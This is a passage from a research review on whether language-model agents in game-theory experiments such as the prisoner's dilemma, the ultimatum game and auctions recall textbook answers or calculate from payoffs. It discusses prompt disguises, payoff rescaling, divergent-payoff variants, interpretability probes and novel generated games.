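A researcher can rescale the payoffs by replacing each payoff x with ax + b, where a is positive. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used 2x + 1, which turns 3, 0, 5 and 1 into 7, 1, 11 and 3. If a game has a physical limit, the limit has to be rescaled too. In the shared-resource game where a total harvest above 70 destroys a stock of 100, the stock, the limit and the harvests must all be multiplied by the same factor.

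New action labels should not hint at which move is cooperative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) has the model answer with a single letter, for blue or yellow, and its prompt never mentions prison or the name of the game. The colour that stands for cooperation and the order in which the prompt lists the colours should both vary at random between runs, since some models favour an option because of its position.

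If researchers make these changes one after another, the change that alters the agents' play suggests the cause. This method can mislead when two features have the same effect. Suppose the name and the labels are each enough to make agents cooperate. Removing the name then changes nothing because the labels are still there, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the name doesn't matter. Restoring one feature at a time to the fully disguised prompt would reveal the mistake. It is also worth running the recognition probe on every version of the prompt, since a disguise is a weak test if the model still recognizes the scenario.

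### The word "Cooperate" and the name of the game

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran such a ladder with four models, each playing 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answering with a single word. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate, averaged over three to five runs for most versions and ten or more for the original.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
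| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium statement removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task without the name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" as labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Only the change of labels made much difference in the three larger models. Llama-3-8B's behaviour depended on a different part of the prompt. It defected in 98% of rounds of the named game, but cooperated about half the time on average when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, and always cooperated after rescaling. Of the four models, it looks most like one replaying a script, because it gave the textbook answer only when the prompt named the textbook game.

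In the bottom row, the three larger models' rates are all near the 50% that random choice would produce, and they varied a good deal from run to run. When the program always took the model's most probable word instead of sampling, those rates became 74%, 8% and 100%. So the disguise ended the uniform cooperation, but it is unclear what, if anything, the models were now responding to.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and the labels "Circle" and "Square". Six of them were social dilemmas, in which the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B almost never cooperated, so it can evidently choose a dominant move under neutral labels, at least in some games. But its play came close to an equilibrium in only 42% of all 48 games, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and 0% for Llama-3-70B. Lekeas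 and Stamatopoulos conclude that a response to words, rather than a lack of competence, keeps these models from playing equilibria. That explanation fits Qwen2.5-72B better than Llama-3-70B, which didn't play equilibria under neutral labels either.

Results from step-by-step prompting limit how far the finding applies to sandboxes, many of which let their agents reason this way. When the prompt for the named game asked the models to think step by step, Llama-3-70B defected in almost every round, and both Qwen models moved most of the way towards defection on average. However, this prompt still stated the equilibrium, so the models may have largely repeated it in their reasoning. The researchers removed that statement only in the one-word version.

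The larger models also stopped cooperating when paired with Llama-3-8B. Every such pair ended in near-constant mutual defection, even with the familiar labels. The word "Cooperate" therefore kept these models cooperating only as long as no model defected, and none did in groups of identical models.

### Looking inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried to find where in the model the word has its effect. A language model passes text through layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the model's internal state. Normally, the model converts only the state after the last layer into a prediction of the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, which gives a rough reading of the answer the model would produce if processing stopped there.

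Researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts with a history of mutual defection. Through the first 24 of its 32 layers, the readings favoured "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then climbed to 95% in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. The two largest models showed a similar late climb, to 97%, but ended at 82% for Llama-3-70B and 59% for Qwen2.5-72B. In Llama-3-8B, the climb appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". It disappeared when the prompt used "Circle" and "Square" instead, and the model mostly repeated whatever move the history contained.

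The climb was also present, and stronger, in Llama-3-8B before it was trained to follow instructions, so the tendency to cooperate probably comes from the general text the model learned from. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that this is because human writing is mostly cooperative in tone. If so, the behaviour comes from training text, but not from reports of prisoner's dilemma experiments.

A lens reading only describes what is going on in the model, so the researchers also intervened. They averaged the model's internal states on contrasting prompts and took the difference as a direction, a pattern of numbers they could add or subtract. Adding enough of it raised the probability of cooperation from 39% to 97%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to below 1%. They also used a more delicate method called clamping, which fixed the amount of this pattern at one layer and at the last word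 of the prompt. The probability of cooperation rose with each increase across twenty settings, from 0% to about 93%, and the model still wrote fluent text.

This is good evidence that the pattern can control the decision in Llama-3-8B, but weaker evidence that it normally does. When the researchers repeated the extraction on fresh prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction, and clamping it never raised cooperation above 51%. Another team using the same method would probably find the direction that doesn't work.

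The lens readings also explain less of the behaviour than the paper suggests. Llama-3-8B's final reading stayed between 36% and 39% in all four versions with the familiar labels, while its actual cooperation ranged from 2% to 100%. The paper also reports that the three models' final readings match how they played after step-by-step reasoning. That comparison counts Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative, but the paper's results table shows the model defecting almost every time in that mode. The readings better match the one-word answers, in which the two large models cooperated and the small one defected. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because the lens experiments left out the chat formatting used in the games.

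The argument that words trigger the behaviour therefore depends mostly on the ladder, which doesn't rule out one alternative. The labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" beside a table of four payoffs may be enough for a model to recognise the prisoner's dilemma, in which case they would have the same effect as naming the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't ask the models what they recognised on each rung. It would be useful to add a prompt with the labels "Help" and "Refuse", which are just as friendly and unfriendly but don't belong to game theory, and another that names the prisoner's dilemma but calls the moves "Circle" and "Square".

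### A community project in place of a public goods game

Some disguises change little. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent chose between two groups, one of which let members reward and punish each other, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members.

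The original prompt called this a public goods game. The disguised prompt described a community project in which members made investments, and renamed the groups "Independent" and "Accountable". Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution barely changed, from 93.5% of its tokens to 94.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or fewer) in 69.3% of decisions under the original prompt and 45.7% under the disguised one.

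Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' strategies, rather than the phrasing, drive the results. The general contrast between the two models did survive, since Llama-3.3-70B never free-rode under either prompt. But o1-mini's free-riding fell by almost 24 points, which is not obviously small. The drop is hard to evaluate because the disguised figures come from a single run and the original ones from five. The researchers made other single runs of the original story with different payoffs, and in those that kept at least 20 tokens per agent, o1-mini's free-riding ranged from 67% to 91%. Its rate in the community project was well below that range, which suggests that the story had some effect, though confirming this would take several runs of each version.

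The story may have encouraged cooperation directly. The new prompt includes a statement that agents' success depends on how well the group collaborates, and a request to think about what might be best for the community. The original contains neither. If o1-mini contributed more because of those sentences, the fall in free-riding doesn't show whether it had recognised the public goods game.

Llama-3.3-70B's steadiness is also ambiguous. The model may have worked out that contributing was worthwhile in a group that could reward it, or it may contribute in almost any game of this kind. It could also have recognised the game despite the disguise, which kept the contribution formula and the punishment tokens.

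### How much harmless rewording changes play

Researchers have to compare the effect of a disguise, like that of the redesigns in the PIMMUR audit, with the effect of harmless rewordings. These rewordings keep the name, story and labels and change only things like sentence structure or layout. If they change cooperation by 2 points and the disguise changes it by 40, the disguise has probably removed something that mattered. If both change it by 40, the result shows only that the model is sensitive to wording.

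*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) compares neutral versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with versions set in stories with a moral side, such as a contract between business partners. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20.1% in the neutral versions to 68.1% in the stories. The paper also tested three paraphrases of the prompt for each of two set-ups, which shifted the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of only 1.8 points. The 48-point rise is far larger than that, so it is clearly an effect of the stories.

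Bin Tareaf did this on a much larger scale with SILICA, the set of games that supplied many of the human benchmarks described earlier. It includes the prisoner's dilemma, public goods, bargaining and naming games, and the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one point less than the other player. The twelve models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, played 9,115 runs in total.

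Each game has four versions: the familiar original, a disguise with the same payoffs, a disguise with different numbers, and a version whose payoffs no longer reward the result known from human experiments. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and found that recognition predicted none of the behavioural measures for the disguised versions.

Bin Tareaf also made single changes to the originals. Some presented the same information differently, for example by turning a persona from a sentence into a table or listing the two actions in the opposite order, and these changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Others altered what the agents were told, such as the persona's content, the game's framing or the instruction to reason first, and these changed behaviour in 56 of 111. Most comparisons set ten runs against thirty, and Bin Tareaf counted only differences that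 passed a strict statistical test, so smaller effects will have gone unnoticed in both groups.

Few of the changes in presentation mattered, but some of the eight that did had very large effects. Swapping the order of the two actions, with every word and payoff unchanged, lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-3-mini formed a convention in 90% of naming-game runs, but in none when the persona was presented as a table. A researcher who disguised the prisoner's dilemma for Qwen3-14B and happened to list the new labels in the other order could see cooperation fall sharply and mistakenly attribute the drop to the loss of the familiar words.

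Disguising a scenario with a new cover story also changes what agents are told. On Bin Tareaf's figures, changes of that sort altered behaviour in 56 of 111 cases, whether or not recognition had anything to do with it. The reasoning instruction had one of the largest effects, lowering Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, which resembles what happened to Llama-3-70B in the named prisoner's dilemma. However, these counts come from small models with any optional reasoning mode turned off, so they can't replace a baseline measured on a current frontier model.

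The best evidence for more capable models comes from Ye and colleagues, who produced the 76-point shift mentioned earlier in GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by changing only the layout of the persona. Every version described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but two copies of the model playing each other cooperated far less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed the history of play mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

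A baseline therefore can't be carried over from one model to another. It also can't be carried over from one part of the prompt to the rest, since rewriting only the history would have made GPT-5.2 look stable. The rewordings should change the same parts of the prompt as the disguise, and each should be run as many times as the disguise.

Ye and colleagues propose making such checks routine through "robustness audits". The researcher first writes down the claim, the changes to test and the criteria for deciding whether the claim survives them. After the audit, the claim gets one of four verdicts: it is robust, it holds only under certain conditions, it depends on details of the implementation, or the evidence is inconclusive. Ye and colleagues don't expect researchers to test everything. A claim that agents *can* cooperate needs only a modest audit, whereas a claim about why they cooperate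 needs one that covers the features most likely to produce the same result for another reason. For a claim about recall, the audit needs to cover the features that a disguise changes by accident.

### Rescaling is not always harmless

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should be the safest change to make when disguising a scenario. Theory predicts no effect, because the best reply to every move stays the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma told as a criminal interrogation, in which each agent tried to keep its penalties low. They multiplied the original penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games per model at each scale, spread over five languages and several combinations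 of personas.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 points |

The highest value always exceeds the lowest, even if the scale has no effect, so the table alone can't show that the scale matters. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and found that this rarely or never produced differences as large as these. The models also responded differently from one another, so averaging all five gives a range of only 15 points and obscures Grok's response.

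The largest departures came at the small scales, where the penalties were fractions. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a persona that called them selfish than with one that called them cooperative. At larger scales, that pattern reversed in Claude and Gemini. The experiment can't show whether the models were responding to small amounts or to decimal points, because the two occurred together.

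Other studies found rescaling mostly harmless, but they used milder changes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which examines whether models cooperate more with players similar to themselves, reports no qualitative effect from multiplying prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 3 or by 10. Replacing each payoff x with 2x + 1 made little difference to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's larger models. In Han and colleagues' data, going from ordinary to very large numbers had no consistent effect across models either. Using moderate whole numbers avoids the scales where the problems were worst, but a particular model may still be sensitive to rescaling, so it should have its own rung on the ladder.

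### What a disguise leaves behind and what it adds

A game can stay recognisable after every word has changed, because the structure of the payoffs is itself a clue. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) illustrates this with a disguised form of tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers sit in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, picking numbers is the same as placing marks on the board. In one variant of this disguise, a Gemini 3.1 model still recognised tic-tac-toe in about a quarter of its reasoning records. Its play stayed almost perfect overall, so it didn't depend on recognising the game. A disguise can therefore provide evidence of calculation when recognition falls but good play remains. Without the count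 of recognised games, the steady play could have meant that the disguise had failed.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to hide than tic-tac-toe, since it consists of little more than four payoffs in a certain order. Removing the story may even make the game easier to recognize. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models on 490 prisoner's dilemmas that contained only payoffs, and the models chose the equilibrium move 91% of the time on average. The same study added explicit payoff numbers to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and on Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Across 14 models, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 points, and choices that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6 points. The numbers may have made the incentives clearer, but they may also have made the task look like a game theory exercise, which a disguise is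 meant to prevent.

Adding a story creates the opposite difficulty, because stories carry expectations about how people should behave. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to whether the prompt described, say, a casual friend or a diplomatic relation, while Llama 2 responded more to the structure of the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that a story about sharing with a friend raises cooperation by about 31 points over a business story with identical payoffs. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not on new runs.

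The labels can also carry moral content. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* includes a moralised prisoner's dilemma in which the agent can either "cooperate fairly" with the other person or "exploit" them for personal gain. The payoffs are the usual ones and the game is not named, so it is a disguised variant by the definition used here, but the wording also marks one choice as wrong. Ye and colleagues found that moralised instructions increased cooperation. Someone who took such a prompt for a neutral disguise might attribute the increase to agents no longer recognising the dilemma.

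Even stories chosen for their moral content can have quite different effects on play. In Backmann and colleagues' experiments, most models cooperated more when the other player was a business partner with a signed contract than when it was a competitor deciding whether to violate users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in the neutral version, but the increase was 48 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Qwen3-235B. A change in play under a single new cover story could therefore come from the loss of the old scenario or from the influence of the new one. The loss of the old scenario is the likelier cause if play changes in the same direction under several stories with different moral associations.

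## Changing the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong

In a divergent-payoff variant, the prompt still reads like the textbook game, but the textbook move now earns fewer points than another move. The researcher therefore knows beforehand which move would suggest recall and which would suggest calculation. With a disguised dilemma, nobody can say beforehand whether a model that no longer recalls the textbook answer should cooperate more or less.

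Researchers have also altered logic puzzles so that the remembered answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) covers 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did clearly worse than people on the altered ones, often because they confidently gave the old solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reproduces instructions for making a famous puzzle trivial with the smallest possible edit. After one such edit to a puzzle about 100 lockers, Gemini still answered 10, as it had for the original. But under the instructions, writers also had to check that large models got the new version wrong, so failure rates on these puzzles can't show how often models fall back on memory in general. A sandbox study would have the same problem if the researcher tried several payoff changes and kept the ones that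 fooled the agents.

### SILICA's four changes

Bin Tareaf built a divergent-payoff variant for four of the games in SILICA.

| Game | Script | Changed rule | What now pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Theory: defect. People: cooperate less over time, especially in the last round | Cooperating earns more whatever the other player does | Cooperating in every round |
| Naming game | Everyone settles on one name | Players earn points for choosing different names | Avoiding the other player's name |
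| Ultimatum game | People often reject offers below about 30 of 100 points | A responder who rejects receives 40 | Rejecting offers below 40 |
| 11–20 game | People most often ask for 17 | The bonus rewards asking for more than the other player, not less | Asking for 20 |

Some of these changes test for recall better than others. Making cooperation more rewarding than defection would expose a model that repeats the textbook prediction of defection, but not one that repeats a story in which players learn to trust each other. Ten of the twelve models already cooperated in at least 73% of rounds of the ordinary dilemma, so if they keep cooperating under the new payoffs, we learn very little about why.

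The 11–20 variant has a similar weakness. In the original game, a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) treats 20 as the natural starting point for this reasoning because it is the highest and most visible number. In the variant, the bonus rewards exceeding the other player, so the same reasoning leads up to 20, the maximum. An agent that works this out gives the same answer as one that simply asks for the most it can.

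Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation in the naming game "is not reversed" when mismatching is rewarded, and treats this as evidence that the finding is robust. It seems to be evidence against robustness, because agents that keep agreeing on a name when agreement loses them points are probably ignoring the payoffs.

### Which ultimatum offers can separate memory from calculation

The ultimatum game is more useful because the typical human response follows a rule with a threshold. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reports that people reject offers below roughly 30% of the sum at high rates. An agent that had learned this rule would reject an offer of 20 and accept one of 50.

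If rejecting earns 40 points, the calculating agent and the agent with the remembered boundary both reject an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 50. They differ only on offers between about 30 and 40. Offered 33, the agent with the remembered boundary accepts and gets 7 points less than the calculating agent, which rejects and gets 40. At 37 it gets 3 points less, and at 40 accepting and rejecting earn the same.

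In SILICA's original design, the same model played both proposer and responder, and seven of the nine models examined never faced an offer in that range. Their offers in the ordinary game suggest why. Seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51 points on average and three offered between 20 and 22, with little variation from run to run. If a responder sees only even splits and accepts them all, we can't tell which offers it would reject. Running more games wouldn't have helped, because the proposers would have kept making the same offers.

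Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with a fixed schedule of nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50. Each responder faced every offer in twenty games under the ordinary rules and twenty with the guaranteed 40. Because every model received the same offers, the results show how each responder decides, but not what outcome two agents would reach by bargaining.

### Where the models drew the line

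In the table, a boundary is the highest offer that a model tends to reject. When rejecting earns 40 points, the correct boundary on this schedule is 37.

| Response to the guaranteed 40 | Model | Boundary before | Boundary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boundary | R1-Distill | not given | 37 |
| Boundary rose | Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Boundary rose | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Boundary fell | Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
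| Boundary fell | Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Boundary appeared | Qwen3-32B | none | 30 |
| Boundary did not move | Three models | unchanged | unchanged |
| No boundary with the guaranteed 40 | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B | | none |

R1-Distill is a small model trained to reason before answering, the only one of its kind in the study. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices fitted the payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for the twelve models.

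Bin Tareaf suggests that reasoning training makes a model more responsive to the situation, but rightly calls this exploratory, because the only such model tested was R1-Distill, which completed only part of the wider set of experiments. A much better test would be to run the same schedule on the Qwen3 models with their optional reasoning mode on and off. This would compare each model with itself, whereas R1-Distill also differs in other ways from the eleven models it was compared with.

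Two of the classifications are debatable. Bin Tareaf describes Qwen2.5-7B as moving part of the way, but it did about as well as R1-Distill unless its choices at other offers were erratic. Its boundary of 40 is past 37, and rejecting 40 costs nothing. Mistral-7B ended closer to the profitable boundary than it began, because it had previously been rejecting even splits. It is classified as moving the wrong way because it rejected less, whereas a payment for rejecting should make an agent reject more.

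With the guaranteed 40, Qwen3-32B rejected offers from 10 to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as someone following the human rule would. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest example of a memorised boundary. But the literature reports the human boundary for the ordinary game, and Qwen3-32B had no boundary in that game. A model replaying the human result should have rejected low offers there too.

The model may instead have responded to the 40 points, but only loosely. It made mistakes only at 33 and 37, where it lost 7 and 3 points, and avoided mistakes that would have lost it 10 or more. Changing the payoff would help distinguish this from recall. If rejecting earned 60 points and the schedule ran up to 80, a memorised boundary would stay near 30, while a loose response to the payoff would put the boundary somewhere in the fifties.

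### What an average rejection rate hides

SILICA scores the share of decisions that fit the altered payoffs. A share of at least 0.70 counts as following the payoffs, at most 0.30 as following the script, and anything between as mixed. In the ultimatum game, each choice has to be scored against the offer the agent faced, because rejecting is right for some offers and wrong for others.

A comparison of five hypothetical responders shows why. Each responder faces the nine scheduled offers equally often. Rejecting an offer pays 40, and accepting an offer of exactly 40 counts as correct.

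| Hypothetical responder | Average rejection rate | Share of choices that fit the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates, rejecting 10 to 37 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Rejects two offers in three at random | 67% | 0.56 |
| Uses the human boundary, rejecting 10 to 30 | 44% | 0.78 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0.67 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0.33 |

The average rejection rate doesn't distinguish the calculating agent from the random one, and it makes the agent that rejects everything look the most responsive to incentives. Scoring each choice fixes both problems but creates another. The agent with the human boundary gets seven of nine offers right, and the rule would classify that score of 0.78 as following the payoffs. Its score is high because memory and calculation agree on most offers in the schedule. Bin Tareaf relies on the boundary instead of the score, since an agent can also score well by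 rejecting almost everything.

Scoring only the offers of 33 and 37 wouldn't work either, because on those two an agent that rejects everything looks the same as one that calculates, and an agent that accepts everything looks the same as one with the human boundary. The easy offers at either end of the schedule reveal the difference, because an agent with the human rule changes its answer somewhere between 10 and 50, while an unresponsive agent never does.

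SILICA contains examples of both extremes. Qwen3-8B took 10 points when it could have had 40. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5-7B rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where rejecting earns nothing.

A general habit of saying yes explains Qwen3-8B's results in all three games better than a remembered script does. A script could account for its acceptances in the ordinary ultimatum game, where game theory's answer is to accept any positive offer, and Teo argues that models generally retrieve such theoretical solutions when a game is famous enough. But Qwen3-8B also cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed all its points in the public goods game, where the theoretical answers are to defect and to contribute nothing.

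### Defecting in a last round where defection never pays

Qwen3-32B's play in the repeated dilemma was better evidence of a script. When cooperating always gave the higher payoff, the model never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess showed some last-round defection of this kind.

Random error should have turned up in earlier rounds too, and a fixed habit of cooperating should have lasted to the end. The usual argument for last-round defection assumes that defecting has the higher payoff in a single round. Here it has the lower payoff, so the model seems to have repeated the argument's conclusion even though the premise was false. Still, it cooperated in more than two-thirds of final rounds, so whatever it remembered usually didn't lead it to defect. Another run that doesn't tell agents which round is last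 would test whether the announcement caused the defections.

Averaging across rounds would also have hidden this result. Nine rounds at 100% cooperation and one at 68% average 96.8%, far above the 70% needed to count as following the payoffs. A researcher looking for recall in a repeated game should therefore score the rounds in which the script has an unusual move separately from the rest.

A model's ability to name a game predicted none of SILICA's behavioural measures. This weakens the simple explanation that an agent identifies the experiment and then copies the published result, but it doesn't rule out recall. With twelve models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and the models also differ in many other respects.

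### Following the script or misreading the rules

An agent may make the unprofitable choice because it ignored the payoffs or because it misunderstood them. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested an early version of the dilemma, known as the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. They ran it 300 times per model in each of five settings, including a business meeting and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 defected often in all five, which looks like the standard prisoner's dilemma answer applied to the wrong game.

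Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-3.5 to explain one of these choices. The model correctly listed its payoffs as 10 or 3 points for cooperating and 5 or 2 for defecting. It then chose to defect because the worst case would earn 2 points, "which is higher than the 3 points" from cooperating. This explanation contains an arithmetic error and doesn't mention a known result, though a single explanation can't account for hundreds of runs.

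GPT-4 did almost the reverse. It tended to call every game a prisoner's dilemma, yet it cooperated every time in the Prisoner's Delight. So a model can misname a game and still choose well in it, which fits SILICA's finding that recognition doesn't predict behaviour.

Auctions show how a model can keep using a familiar rule of thumb under rules it doesn't suit. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so it makes sense to bid less than the item is worth to you. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. There, a bidder who values an item at 33 but bids 22 loses to a rival's bid of 28 and misses a profit of 5. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) collected about 11,000 bids from GPT-4o under these two rules and a third-price rule. GPT-4o's stated plan was to bid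 below its value in 66% of first-price, 68% of second-price and 60% of third-price cases, and its bids averaged 82% to 88% of value under all three rules.

GPT-4o was probably applying the everyday advice to leave yourself a margin. It wasn't copying laboratory results, because people tend to bid too *much* in second-price auctions. But it may also have misinterpreted the rules. When Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, the average error across GPT-4o and three other older models fell from $3.20 to $1.95. The explanation should have made little difference if the models had already interpreted the rules correctly and were just following a rule of thumb.

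A sandbox researcher can check this by asking the agent, outside the simulation, what it would earn from each move. The researcher should also ask which amount is larger, since GPT-3.5 stated its payoffs correctly but failed to compare them. An agent that answers correctly and still plays the old move is much more likely to be recalling it than one that answers incorrectly. SILICA has no such check, so some of its apparent script-following could be due to misread payoffs, particularly in models this small.

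Another limit of SILICA is that Bin Tareaf designed, ran and analysed the study alone, and no independent analyst reviewed the code, although the transcripts and code are public. Bin Tareaf lists the dilemma, the naming game and the 11–20 game as having scoring thresholds fixed before the first run, but does not list the ultimatum game. The ultimatum results are the most informative in the study, so they would be the ones to replicate first.

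### Comparable tests on frontier models

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on recent commercial models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They had models play a repeated dilemma against scripted partners who were either generous or exploitative, and a "harmony game" in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did not cooperate reliably in the harmony game, which suggests they may have been matching surface patterns instead of reasoning about the payoffs. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated there.

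In the ordinary dilemma, the newer models' choices depended heavily on the partner's strategy and reputation, so they weren't cooperating with everyone. Together, the two games are good evidence that these models respond to payoffs. De Melo and colleagues loosely attribute the change to reasoning, but note that the newer models also differ in training data, scale and safety training.

A high overall cooperation rate could still hide an effect like Qwen3-32B's, because an agent that defects only in the last round of a twenty-round game cooperates 95% of the time. In the last round of the ordinary dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating and others regularly defected. Defection pays there, so it isn't evidence of a script, but the last round of the harmony game is worth checking separately for the models that defected.

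In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) changed the 11–20 game so that the published solution no longer works. Players ask for between 50 and 70 points and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player, but only 8 for asking for one less. If the other player asks for 70, the familiar move of asking for 69 earns 69 + 8 = 77 points, while asking for 68 earns 68 + 24 = 92.

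Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on this game and three others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described how many steps ahead the opponent was thinking, the models mostly played well. Their errors came from reasoning too many or too few steps, not from replying poorly to the move they expected. A model stuck on the published solution would have replied poorly. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out how far ahead the opponent was thinking from 30 past moves, which is closer to what agents do in a sandbox. Zhang and Sarkar also cite Georgousis and colleagues, who found that models kept playing the standard strategy after a change in payoffs moved the equilibrium, so the evidence on newer models is mixed.

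The most striking failure by a recent model was in the auction study. Claude Sonnet 5 usually bid its exact value in second-price auctions, but in 145 of its 1,650 plans it derived the equilibrium of a *first-price* auction, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Its bids in those cases were $8.81 too low on average. Most of these plans came from a single rewording of the rules, which described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 did not make this mistake under any wording.

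Sonnet 5's derivation was correct for a different auction, so the model recalled a method and applied it to the wrong game. The same can happen with a divergent-payoff variant, which changes one rule of a familiar game, because the agent may solve the original. The researcher should word the new rule in several ways before concluding that a model sticks to the old answer.

None of these three studies repeated SILICA's schedule of ultimatum offers. Doing so with a current frontier model would cost very little, since it takes only 360 short calls per model: twenty games for each of nine offers, both with and without the guaranteed 40.

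## Using games the model cannot have read about

A divergent-payoff variant still resembles a textbook game, and an agent may solve the textbook version by mistake, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in some auctions. A game that nobody has written about has no textbook version, so an agent can't succeed by repeating a published answer. Failure is harder to interpret because new games are usually more difficult as well as less familiar.

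### Three kinds of novelty

The smallest change is to put new numbers in a known structure, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with their 48 random two-player games. Nobody has published solutions to those payoff tables, so a model cannot have memorized them. But it could still use the general method for solving payoff tables that textbooks teach, and a random table may turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma.

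A new structure changes the rules themselves, such as who moves when, what each player knows and what earns points. A program could combine a betting round with an auction and let players pay to see an opponent's card. Standard methods may still apply, but the agent has to work out how. It can also draw on general advice, such as when to bluff.

The most ambitious option is a setting with no counterpart in the literature, and Barrie and Törnberg have called for a wholly new game. Researchers will find it hard to know whether a game is new, because people have probably written about something similar whenever a group has something to share, divide or agree on. If a model was trained on that writing, the resemblance may affect its output even if the researcher doesn't notice it.

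### Generating games and scoring play

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple generator, which draws a whole number between −9 and 9 for each cell of a payoff table. One number per cell is enough because the games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

There is no human benchmark for such a game, but a researcher can calculate how far play is from equilibrium. Exploitability is the total that the players could gain if each switched to the best reply while the other stayed put. Let A be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their moves. Then

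exploitability = (largest entry of Aq) − (smallest entry of pA).

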